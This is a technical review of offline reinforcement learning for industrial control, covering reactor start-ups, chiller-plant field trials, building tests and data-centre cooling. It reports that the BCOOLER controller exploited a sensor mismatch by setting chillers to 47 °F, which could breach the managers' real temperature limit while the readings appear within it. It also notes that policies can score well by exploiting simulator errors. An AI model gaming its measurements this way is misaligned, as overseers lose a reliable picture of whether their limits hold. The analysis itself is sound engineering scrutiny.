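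IQL then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by e<sup>β(Q−V)</sup>. At β = 0, all actions count equally. At β = 0.1 per kW, a record at 24 °C counts about 20 times as much as one at 27 °C. Higher τ and β allow more improvement over average practice but make the result depend on fewer records.

### Reactor start-ups and paper grades

Plants still rely on experienced operators for start-ups and changes of product grade, and many of those operators are retiring. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON* (hybrid offline learning and online optimisation), proposed learning these procedures from plant logs. A model called a critic predicts the total reward of taking an action and then continuing past practice. At each step, a numerical search picks the action with the highest predicted reward after deductions for abrupt moves and for unfamiliar combinations of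 situation and action. Unfamiliarity is measured by the error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, because the error is larger for unfamiliar inputs.

HOFLON was tested on a simulated polymerisation reactor. The controller had to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the temperature near 350 K. It did this by adjusting the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The reaction gives off heat and can run out of control. The training data came from 100 simulated start-ups of 100 hours each, with a decision every half hour.

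Over 100 test runs each, HOFLON averaged a total reward of 13,044 and IQL 10,583, compared with 10,135 for the past runs. HOFLON's average even exceeded the best past run, which scored 12,327. These "historical" runs came from proportional-integral controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term), not from human operators. The team had multiplied its base tuning constants by random factors between 0.3 and 1.0, so the result shows an advantage over mostly weakened controllers.

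The other test was a change of paper grade, from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and from 7% to 17% ash, with moisture constant at 9%. HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than the past runs, but its errors in paper weight were modestly larger. Whether that is "no worse" depends on which properties matter to the mill's customers. The total rewards printed for the past runs and for IQL are identical to those for the reactor, presumably by mistake, so the tracking errors are more usable.

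*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much HOFLON depends on its penalty for unfamiliar actions. It also replaces the critic, an ensemble of decision trees, with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is generally larger where records are scarce. The new controller maximises μ − κσ, less a small deduction for abrupt moves. A higher κ keeps it closer to recorded practice but may make it miss real improvements. Each version ran 15 start-ups on the simulated reactor.

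| Critic | Penalty for unfamiliar actions | Failed start-ups | Median reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder (HOFLON) | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 |
| Gaussian process | None (κ = 0) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 |
| Gaussian process | κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 |

When an action is far from those in the records, a Gaussian process predicts the average of its training data, however dangerous the action is. In the 13 failures, the controller raised the coolant to its limit of 400 K, although no past run had gone above 344.4 K, and the reactor reached 553 to 568 K. The same critic had explained 97.8% of the variation in five recorded runs held out of its training. Those runs contained only ordinary actions, so they did not test its predictions for actions far outside the records.

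HOFLON's own penalty worked differently than designed. In a typical start-up situation, it varied by at most 0.024 reward units across all possible actions, while the critic's predictions varied by 247. The penalty could therefore change the choice only between actions with nearly equal predictions, but this was enough to prevent the four failures. Such actions are common because decision trees predict the same value across a range of inputs.

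Chan and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the new controller can fall below past practice. Apart from a small deduction for abrupt moves, the bound is the average of 2κσ divided by 1 − γ. They call it a heuristic justification and "not a performance guarantee". With κ = 3, γ = 0.9 and the median σ of 4.3 from the unseen runs, the bound is about 258, while holding both targets perfectly earns a discounted reward of 500. The derivation assumes that the true value lies within κσ of the prediction at every state the controller visits. For one fixed action and a well-calibrated model, μ − 3σ exceeds the true value only 0.13% of the time. But the search compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest score, which favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

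### Correcting actions at the last moment

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* adds a correction after the policy has chosen its action. A neural network learns from the records to predict a cost *c*, the combined distance of temperature and concentration from their targets. Its structure makes the predicted cost bowl-shaped in the action, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The controller then adjusts each proposed action:

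$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\frac{\partial c(s,a)}{\partial a}$$

A larger step size η speeds up the response but can cause overshoot and instability.

The study used a similar simulated reactor, with 100 past runs for each of three tasks. The scores below are averages on a scale where the worst past run is 0 and the best is 100.

| | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
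| Past runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction helped behaviour cloning a great deal, especially on the upward grade change, where the copied policy had responded sluggishly. It did not change IQL's overall average. The printed average for corrected IQL is 92.3, but its three scores average 92.0, the same as without correction. IQL's worst start-up improved from 72.7 to 81.1, which may matter more to an owner worried about rare bad runs.

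Here too, accuracy on the records was a poor guide to control. On the upward grade change, an ordinary network without the bowl shape explained 99% of the variation in costs, against 73% for the network with it, but its corrections worked less well. The two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant temperature.

The word "safety" could mislead here, because the predicted cost measures distance from the targets and includes no separate temperature limit, and the correction does not restrict the adjusted action to the range of the records.

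### Test data and real plant records

In the table, IQL scored far above the average past run but below the best past run on all three tasks. The tuning of the past controllers varied by up to a factor of ten, so their average includes many poor runs. A real plant usually runs on one carefully chosen tuning. On these figures, an owner whose controller already performs like the best past run would get worse performance by switching to IQL.

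Random exploration in the data has the same effect. Suppose a working policy scores 100, and the researchers replace some of its actions with random ones to make the records more varied, lowering the average score in the data to 80. A learned policy that scores 90 then counts as a 10-point improvement, although installing it would lower the plant's score by 10 points. The added variety also makes learning easier, because the records include the results of more actions.

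Qin and colleagues compared how much algorithms improved on the policy that produced their data, using a popular set of exploratory test data and closely matched tasks whose data stayed near a working policy. The gain was larger with the exploratory data in 10 of 12 comparisons. On a simulated walking robot, CQL gained 63.7 points with the exploratory data and 14.3 with the narrow data. Another algorithm gained 56.1 points with the exploratory data but lost 8.4 with the narrow data.

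They also ran seven learning methods, including behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, on 52 tasks with mostly narrow data. Some of the tasks simulated industrial equipment or energy storage in buildings. Even when the team chose each algorithm's settings by test runs on the simulator, only CQL did significantly better than the working policy. The six methods other than cloning failed to beat it in 152 of 312 comparisons. Increasing the data from 1,000 recorded sequences to 10,000 raised the average score of only three methods. More records of the same few actions add little information about other actions.

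*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) tested how exploration affects offline learning in press hardening, a process that shapes hot steel sheet and cools it in the press. The study trained CQL on five datasets with exploration rates from 0 to 0.8 and compared the resulting policies with a dynamic baseline and a fixed industry-standard policy. Offline learning could improve on the policy that generated the data, but its success depended heavily on how good and how exploratory that policy was. Few factory owners would allow a rate of 0.8, which by the usual convention means that four in five decisions are random.

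*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) trained its offline policies on records from an entirely random policy in a simulated chip factory. That is a hard test of learning from poor decisions, but it does not test learning from records with too little variety, which is the problem with a working factory's records.

### Judging a policy before it runs

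A team usually trains many candidate policies but can try only one or two on the plant. Off-policy evaluation uses the records alone to estimate how each candidate would perform, so the team can choose among them and decide whether any is good enough to try.

The basic method is importance sampling, which some of the proofs also use. It fails on most industrial controllers because they always give the same command in the same situation. As Bloor and colleagues point out, a recorded sequence gets a weight of zero as soon as the new policy would have chosen a different command. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't help when all the weights are zero.

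Fitted Q evaluation avoids these weights. It repeatedly adjusts the estimated value of each recorded action towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

and then averages the estimated value of the new policy's actions over the starting situations. But the formula needs a value for the new policy's next action, which may appear nowhere in the records. The evaluation can therefore repeat the overestimate that made the policy look attractive in the first place.

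Qin and colleagues tested both approaches for choosing among trained policies. When they chose by test runs on the simulator, CQL had an average rank of 2.19 among ten methods and the working policy 4.88. When they chose by fitted Q evaluation, CQL fell to 4.35, and the working policy and its copy shared first place at 3.33. Weighted importance sampling also put the working policy ahead of every learned method. Training had therefore produced good policies, but the evaluation did not reliably identify them. A plant owner choosing by test runs would have to let every candidate control the plant, including the bad ones.

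In the chip-factory study, training error was only weakly related to a policy's actual performance, so it is no substitute for measuring performance directly.

Bloor and colleagues call off-policy evaluation "underexplored" in process engineering and conclude that it needs better methods before engineers can rely on it. Like the proofs, off-policy evaluation assumes that the plant does not change. Several of the projects they survey, including one on acidity control in algae ponds and another on a distillation column, trained a policy offline and then kept adjusting it in operation.

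Durkin and colleagues suggest a shadow trial as an intermediate step. The learned controller receives live measurements and logs the actions it would take, while the existing system runs the plant. Engineers can then see how often the two choose different actions and whether any action proposed by the learned controller would come close to a safety limit. The trial poses no risk to the plant, but it cannot show what would have happened if the plant had followed the proposals. Durkin and colleagues do not say how large a difference should count as a warning.

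### What simulation can and cannot show

A simulator allows a fairer comparison of controllers than a plant does. Chan and colleagues gave every controller the same starting state and the same sequences of measurement noise, so any difference in the results came from the controllers. They could also repeatedly let a simulated reactor overheat by 200 K, which nobody would do with a real one, to find out which part of the method prevented overheating.

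None of the 15 start-ups failed, but even if they had been independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, because they combined five trained critics with only three noise sequences. The team had also chosen κ = 3 on those same sequences, using a different version of the critic. Plant parameters and outside disturbances never varied.

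The simulated reactor is also simpler than a real one. Its equations assume perfect mixing and leave out how the liquid thickens as polymer builds up. In Durkin and colleagues' test, the controller received noise-free readings of the initiator and of the short-lived radicals that drive the reaction, neither of which a plant would normally measure. The version used for convex action correction more realistically gave the controller neither reading.

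Training and testing on the same simulator also avoids the problem of equipment aging in between, because the same equations produce the records and the test. The simulated "operators" were PI controllers that acted only on measured values, so nothing missing from the records, like the rattle of the pump in the earlier example, could influence their actions.

A simulator built from plant data is more realistic, but only where there are data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) built one from past experiments on DIII-D, a real fusion machine, and found that no offline method was best on all four of its control tasks. The simulator and the policy both have to extrapolate to actions that were never tried on the machine, so a policy can do well in such a test by exploiting the simulator's errors.

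Even a good simulator can rank controllers wrongly, as the reversed cost ranking on the research factory's heating network suggests.

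## Alternating-day trials in two commercial cooling plants

Few learned controllers have been tested in controlled comparisons at real plants, with worn equipment, faulty sensors and people inside the building. In 2022, Luo and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-control supplier Trane published such a comparison. They alternated between a learned controller and the existing written rules at two working chiller plants. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

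One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. The survey treats the trials as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

### How the trials compared the controllers

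Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers alternated daily, so each ran the plant for about 45 days. Every two weeks, each controller ran once on each day of the week, which matters because demand for cooling follows a weekly pattern.

The conditions one controller leaves affect the next, so the team excluded the first two hours of data after each handover. With daily switching, that excludes 2 hours in 24. Rawat describes a trial at the ride-hailing company DiDi that alternated two dispatch systems every three hours. In a cooling plant, that schedule would have left only one usable hour in three.

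Alternating days doesn't give the two controllers identical weather, so the team also grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

| Conditions | Hours under the rules | Hours under the learned controller | Power, rules | Power, learned controller | Saving |
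|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 40 | 60 | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot, high load | 60 | 40 | 600 kW | 582 kW | 3% |

Without matching, the learned controller averages 335 kW and the rules 440 kW. Most of this apparent 24% saving comes from cooler weather. With matching, the savings are 15% and 3%, which average to 9% because each group has 100 hours in total. If each controller had run all 200 hours, the rules would have used 80,000 kWh and the learned controller 75,200 kWh. The saving on the electricity bill is therefore only 6%, because the hot hours use most of the energy.

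Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatt-hours. The choice could matter because their controller's savings over the rules were largest in cool weather at low load and smaller in hot, busy hours. They suggest the savings shrank because equipment running near full capacity leaves a controller few choices.

Matching by load also guards against a distortion that Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, suspect in many short building tests. A cooling controller can appear to save energy by letting rooms drift warmer, which leaves heat stored in the walls and furniture for the next controller to remove. The Trane trials compared each hour of low load only with other hours of equally low load, so the learned controller got no credit for simply cooling less.

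The published savings have no confidence interval, and 45 days per controller is a modest sample because neighbouring hours are alike. The trials also took place as the seasons were changing. One ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August, so it included no winter. Its measured saving grew over time, and Luo and colleagues think the cause could be more training data, software fixes during the trial or cooler autumn weather.

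The controller's reward counted only the chiller plant's energy use. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chiller, but it can make the fans inside the buildings use more energy to deliver the same cooling, which a meter on the plant would not record.

The energy figures count as an improvement only if the buildings stayed as comfortable as before. For one of the trials, Luo and colleagues plot how often each controller stayed within each of the 24 state constraints. They call the rates comparable and say the learned controller met the limits most of the time, but they give no overall percentage, so a small increase in violations is possible.

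### Choosing one command from 100,000

The team's controller, BCOOLER, uses ten neural networks. Each takes the 50 sensor readings and one candidate set of twelve settings and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each state constraint, it also predicts the highest or lowest value that the measurement will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so their predictions tend to differ where the records contain little data.

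Every five minutes, the software builds a list of candidates. Even a coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting gives about 10 million combinations. The software discards those that break an action constraint while it builds the list, which leaves about 100,000, and it samples most densely near the current settings. The networks then score every candidate, all within about a minute. A candidate stays on the list only if

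$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$$

for every state constraint with an upper limit *u*. Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average of the ten predictions, σ<sub>c</sub> is their standard deviation, and α is 1. From the remaining candidates, the controller normally takes the one with the lowest μ<sub>E</sub> + ασ<sub>E</sub>, where *E* stands for energy use.

The controller explores in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day. It then picks a candidate at random, favouring those with a low μ<sub>E</sub> − ασ<sub>E</sub>, so greater uncertainty now makes a candidate more likely to be picked. Three invented candidates illustrate both rules, with a supply temperature limit of 45 °F.

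| Candidate | Predicted power | Spread | Predicted highest temperature | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 kW | 5 kW | 44.2 °F | 0.3 °F |
| B | 392 kW | 20 kW | 44.3 °F | 0.4 °F |
| C | 380 kW | 10 kW | 44.8 °F | 0.5 °F |

Candidate C has the lowest predicted power, but its temperature plus one standard deviation is 45.3 °F, so the controller removes it. Of the remaining two, the controller picks A, which has the lower score (405 against B's 412). When the controller explores, B scores 372 against A's 395 and becomes the more likely choice. Trying B shows whether its low predicted power was real. Exploratory commands pass through the same filters as the others, so the controller never tries an action that it predicts will break a limit.

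BCOOLER's penalty of one standard deviation is mild compared with the three that Chan and colleagues subtracted in the simulated reactor start-ups. The standard deviation also measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. All ten learn from the same records, so they can all miss an effect that those records don't show.

BCOOLER's networks learn only from the power and temperatures that followed each recorded action, so they do not spread overestimates to earlier steps as Q-learning can. But the search over 100,000 candidate actions can still select one because its prediction is too optimistic, and the uncertainty penalty only partly guards against this.

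A 15-minute forecast is too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the machines, the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one required confidence that the others could carry the load for that long. The team instead wrote rules for the number of running chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data. The old system still chose the order in which the chillers started, because the effects of that order take weeks to appear, and the networks controlled the remaining settings. Part of the measured saving may therefore come from better hand-written rules.

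### Limits on commands and limits on results

BCOOLER could guarantee that its commands satisfied the 59 action constraints, even when its networks were wrong, because checking a command against those constraints required no forecast. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

BCOOLER satisfies the 24 state constraints only as far as its predictions are right, because the weather, the building's occupants and the condition of the machines also affect the measurements. Some of the limits change too. For one temperature cap, the software had to recalculate the maximum from other measurements and from numbers the facility manager had chosen.

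A common alternative is to include a penalty for each violation in the reward. The facility managers accepted small violations, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them. BCOOLER therefore filters candidates first, then ranks the remaining ones by energy.

Even the guaranteed limits depended on the managers' list being complete and consistent. The managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other. At times the filters removed every candidate action, leaving the controller with nothing it was permitted to send. The team traced these failures to particular combinations of limits and worked with Trane to fix them.

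Other limits were too strict, though not contradictory. Engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, and several times they found that the old rules took actions BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take. They relaxed those limits, which made the comparison fairer. But because some limits changed during a trial, a single violation rate is harder to interpret.

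### Old records that held too little information

The early models ignored the actions because the old rules had hardly varied them. To fix this, the team first wrote tests of whether a model's predictions matched known relationships in the plant. For example, running two chillers takes more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships from their own knowledge and past data. They averaged a model's errors on all of them into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. But such tests favour predictions that match the engineers' expectations, so a model that correctly predicted a surprising effect would score badly.

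The team then cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and let different parts of the network use different subsets. With fewer sensor readings, the model had to use the actions. The team accepted that this sometimes increased its ordinary prediction error.

The model still could not learn some effects, such as how the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. Luo and colleagues suspected that settings in the old data changed together too closely for the model to separate their effects. For example, if the old rules start a second pump whenever the load passes a certain level, the data never include both one-pump and two-pump operation at the same load.

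The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and discarding the records of the old rules, even though those were about ten times as numerous. A plant produces about 300 records a day, so three months of alternating control yield only about 13,000 from the learned controller, of which about 650 are exploratory. The team retrained the networks each day with the newest data included.

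This decision is evidence against the idea that a plant's existing records are enough to train its next controller. The records in these plants came from operation under one fixed set of rules, so they held little evidence about other ways of running the equipment. More years under the same rules would not have added any. That evidence came from letting the learned controller run the equipment and observing the results. With so little variety in the records, SPIBB would also be unable to improve on the existing rules.

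The controller also has to start work before it has much useful data. According to Luo and colleagues, a facility manager expects the system to match the old rules "within a few weeks". That is a weaker requirement than doing no worse from the first day.

The case for discarding the old records rests on judgement rather than measurement. The trials were too short for a proper test, which would have needed two versions of the controller to run side by side through a range of weather. The team reports no such comparison for any of its fixes. Discarding old records also leaves a controller that starts in July with no winter data of its own. The conclusion may not apply to plants that people run by hand. Operators differ from one another and change their minds, so their records may contain more of the variety that these records lacked.

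### Drifting sensors and the 47 °F setpoint

The plants also changed during the trials. Dirt and mineral scale build up inside a chiller over months and reduce its efficiency, which jumps back up after cleaning. Trane's software for turning BCOOLER's commands into equipment signals changed several times. Some sensors stuck at one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits that applied to them.

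Slow drift is harder to notice than a stuck sensor. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it flows straight into the common supply pipe, so a sensor at the chiller and another in the pipe should give almost the same reading. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that they had drifted apart. At one point the relationship between them jumped because someone had recalibrated the chiller sensors.

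BCOOLER learned to exploit one such mismatch. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) as measured in the common pipe, but each chiller controlled its temperature by its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher. A chiller set to 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading up to the 45 °F limit. This saved energy because warmer water takes less work to produce.

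The gain was harmless if the chiller's sensor read too high, because the water really was at 45 °F. If the pipe sensor read too low, the water was at 47 °F, and the controller had broken the limit the managers cared about while appearing to stay within it. A learned controller can only keep the sensor readings within a limit. The old rules, with their 45 °F setpoint, would have stayed within the limit in both cases.

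Repairing the chiller's sensor creates a further risk. Suppose a technician corrects it overnight. The next morning, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F in the common pipe, 2 °F above the limit. Daily retraining corrects the model slowly, because it adds only one day of new records to weeks of old ones that show the mismatch. Until the model is corrected, the controller performs worse than it did before the repair.

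The saving in this example did not require learning. A technician could have recalibrated the chiller's sensor against a reference thermometer, and the old rules would then have achieved that part of the 9% or 13%. But the technician would have to return regularly to recheck the sensor, whereas BCOOLER adjusted to the mismatch without anyone having noticed it.

Other savings did not depend on faulty equipment. The old rules kept the water returning from the cooling towers at a fixed temperature. BCOOLER varied the temperature and made the water colder on average, which uses more fan power but saves more power in the chillers.

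### Handing control back to the old rules

The old rules ran the plant until an operator switched BCOOLER on, and they took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or produced no valid action. Either Trane or the Google and DeepMind team could also switch it off if they disliked its recommendations. After a manual shut-off, only Trane could switch it back on, which gave people time to find the cause of a fault before it could recur.

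The fallback limited the damage from any single error. However, it activated only after a limit was exceeded by more than the tolerated amount, so it could not prevent the first violation, and it did not protect against an inaccurate sensor or a limit that nobody had written down. It also did not stop a controller from wasting energy while staying within every limit, a problem that only the comparison between days could reveal.

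Automatic returns to the old rules also complicate the results. Luo and colleagues do not report how often they happened, or which controller's total includes the rest of such a day. If those hours counted towards the old rules, the rules' total would include the situations that BCOOLER could not handle. Matching by temperature and load would only partly correct for this, because a faulty sensor or an unusual event can occur in any weather.

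### Later field tests

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field tests of model predictive control and reinforcement learning in buildings. Only 16 of them tested reinforcement learning. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. The Trane trials had all three safeguards the reviewers looked for: a measured baseline instead of a simulated one, control of the whole building or a large part of it, and at least seven days of testing.

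Tests without these safeguards reported larger savings. In commercial buildings, energy savings weighted by test length averaged 27% when the controller ran part of a building and 13% when it ran all of it. Tests shorter than a week averaged 41%, though there were only four of them, and longer tests averaged 15%. Tests against a simulated baseline averaged 23%, and those against a measured baseline averaged 17%. Researchers usually have to tune these simulations by hand, and the reviewers warn that this tuning may unintentionally make the old controller look wasteful. Savings of 9% and 13% are ordinary by comparison, which makes them easier to believe.

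Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out why controlling a few rooms is misleading. If a controller lets one zone cool down in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring zones, and their heating has to make up for it. For two zones with the same energy price, when that price changes slowly, the size of the error relative to the true saving is

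$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where α<sub>12</sub> measures how easily heat flows between the zones and α<sub>10</sub> how easily it flows from the controlled zone to the outdoors. A room with no outside wall has an α<sub>10</sub> of zero, and its entire apparent saving is false.

They illustrate this with a simulated building during five cold days in Indiana. The controller ran a quarter of the floor area and cut that zone's heating cost by $1.83, or 18%, but the cost of heating the rest rose by $1.21, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5%. Of the 46 commercial-building papers in the earlier review that controlled only part of a building, none explicitly corrected for heat flow between that part and the rest.

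The review's list of learned-control tests fits the pattern.

| Place and year of publication | Controlled space | Length | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, 2022 | Three-storey mixed-use building | 365 days | Measured | 13.1–14.3% less energy |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2024 | One office | 49 days | Simulated | 68% fewer temperature violations, similar energy use |
| Syracuse, New York, 2024 | One office | 25–27 days | Measured | 18–38.6% less energy |

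The Syracuse range covers both reinforcement learning and model predictive control. The Nashville test is the most informative of the three for an owner because it covered a full year. Its result is close to those of the Trane trials.

Most of these tests compare a learned controller with the building's existing controls. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) adds a stronger baseline, Guideline 36, which is a published set of high-performance operating rules from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Yoon, Li and colleagues (2022) had already installed these rules in a two-storey research building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as described in *Implementation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control Logic into Oak Ridge National Laboratory*. The 2024 study ran three field tests in that building, one with conventional control,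 one with Guideline 36 and one with reinforcement learning.

| Reduction in heating and cooling energy against conventional control | Guideline 36 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Field measurements | 45% | 66% |
| Annual estimate from a calibrated building model | 42% | 54% |

Modern written rules delivered most of the improvement without any learning. Reinforcement learning used 38% less energy than Guideline 36 in the field measurements and 21% less in the annual estimate. The weather during the separate tests may account for some of that gap. A building owner with old rules could therefore hear of a 66% saving, when learning would save only about a fifth compared with modern written rules.

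Model predictive control is another strong alternative. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced a house's electricity use by 20.9% and predictive control by 18.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for reinforcement learning runs from 2.6% to 38.4%, which is good evidence that the learned controller did better than the baseline but very little evidence of how much better. Only 9% of the papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed give such an interval.

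Commercial use has continued, but the evidence is less detailed. Trane bought BrainBox AI in January 2025, according to ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*. That December, ACHR News' *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) carried Trane and AWS's announcement of results from BrainBox's system at three Amazon grocery warehouses. Climate Control News' *Groundbreaking AI deployment* reports an energy saving of nearly 15%, more than double the original target. The figure is plausible given the results of the Trane trials, but it comes from the seller and its customer. *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (2025) describes broad adoption of learned building control as still "elusive".

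The cost of installation may be one reason. For Luo and colleagues' fixes, machine-learning researchers, cooling engineers and facility managers had to work together for a long time, although a checklist of data faults from the first site made the work at the second quicker. Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues mention such costs. One of them, on predictive control of two office floors in Berkeley, reports a 40% energy saving and 239 person-days of work.

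## Trials in server rooms and coal-fired power stations

In the Trane trials, the two controllers alternated daily, and the team eventually discarded the records of the old rules. Two Chinese projects instead trained their controllers only on existing plant records and tested them by comparing one period with another. The computer scientist Xianyuan Zhan led both projects. In the earlier one, at the technology company JD, the controller advised operators on burning coal in four power stations. In the later one, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, it ran the cooling units in two server rooms.

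### Predicting heat flow in a server room

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the server-room controller in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The two rooms are in a large commercial data centre, and their servers run a video-sharing website. Chilled water from a central plant flows to 10 air-cooling units in one room and 11 in the other, and the units blow cold air into the aisles between the server racks. Each unit has a fan and a water valve. Previously, PID controllers adjusted both, using temperature setpoints that staff rarely changed. The air in the cold aisles must stay below 25 °C.

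Every five minutes, the learned controller sends a fan speed and a valve opening directly to each unit, or 22 commands for 11 units. It therefore replaces the PID loops, which the controller in the Trane trials left in place.

The team had about 320,000 records, from 20 months in Room A and 15 months in Room B. The records covered a narrow range of actions because PID controllers with nearly fixed setpoints had produced them. To make better use of the data, the team built some knowledge of the room into its model, a graph neural network that represents every sensor and cooling unit as a point and passes information only along chosen links. Engineers linked each sensor to its neighbours and to nearby cooling units, so the network did not have to learn the room's layout from the data.

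The model also has to pass a consistency check. One part, *f*, predicts how the room will change over the next step. Another part, *g*, starts from the predicted result and works out the change with time running backwards. The two changes should cancel, so training penalises

$$\ell = \big\|\,f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\ z_a\big)\,\big\|^2$$

where *z<sub>s</sub>* and *z<sub>a</sub>* are the network's compressed descriptions of the situation and the action. In plain temperatures, if *f* predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.4 °C, *g* should give −0.4 °C. If it gives −0.1 °C, the sum is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09.

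Zhan and colleagues justify this term by time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics work the same in both directions of time. Heat in a server room doesn't behave that way, since warm and cold air mix and don't separate again by themselves. But the term only requires the two predictions to describe the same step consistently, which is reasonable for any process. The check can expose situations that the model has learned badly, but not errors that both parts of the model share, and both parts learned from the same records.

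The policy π then maximises, on average over the recorded situations *s* and actions *a*,

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))$$

The first two terms come from TD3+BC, which balances estimated value against distance from the old controller's actions. The third applies the consistency check to the policy's choices. It discourages unfamiliar actions where the forward and backward predictions disagree, but lets the policy move further from past practice where they agree. The weight λ was the only setting the team tuned between experiments, and raising it moderately saved more energy.

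The controller enforces its temperature limit only through a penalty in the reward, so no command is forbidden. The penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is proportional to ln(1 + e<sup>T−ρ</sup>), where *T* is the temperature and ρ the limit. This logarithm rises smoothly from 0.13 at 2 °C below the limit to 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 °C above it. Luo and colleagues had instead filtered out any action they predicted would break a limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not keep the room safe under some special conditions, and they name better handling of constraints as future work.

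The software also averages the policy's last five outputs before sending a command. This protects the fans from abrupt changes, but a new decision takes 20 minutes to reach its full effect.

### From four cooling units to all of them

At first, the data centre's owner let the controller run only four units in each room, in pairs on opposite sides, and left the rest under PID control. If the four had failed to cool properly, the other six or seven could have made up some of the difference. Before each deployment, the team compared candidate policies by off-policy evaluation and inspected their proposed commands without carrying them out. After the early tests went well, the owner let the controller run six units and finally all of them.

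The team judged efficiency by the energy the cooling units used as a percentage of the energy the servers used.

| Control | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5 and 6 May, 6.5 and 7.5 hours | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units | 7 to 9 May, 6.5 or 7.5 hours a day | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units | 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned, all units | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

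Zhan and colleagues report savings of 15–21% in Room A and 14–20% in Room B. Most of the saving came with the first four units, and extending learned control to all of them added only three to six percentage points. If all the units in a room had drawn equal power under PID, the four under learned control must have roughly halved theirs. That takes a fan speed about 20% lower, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed.

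The percentages cover every cooling unit in the room, including those still under PID control. If the four units had saved energy by shifting cooling load to the others, the others' extra consumption would have appeared in the total. Many tests in parts of buildings don't measure that extra consumption, which is why Khabbazi and Kircher distrust them.

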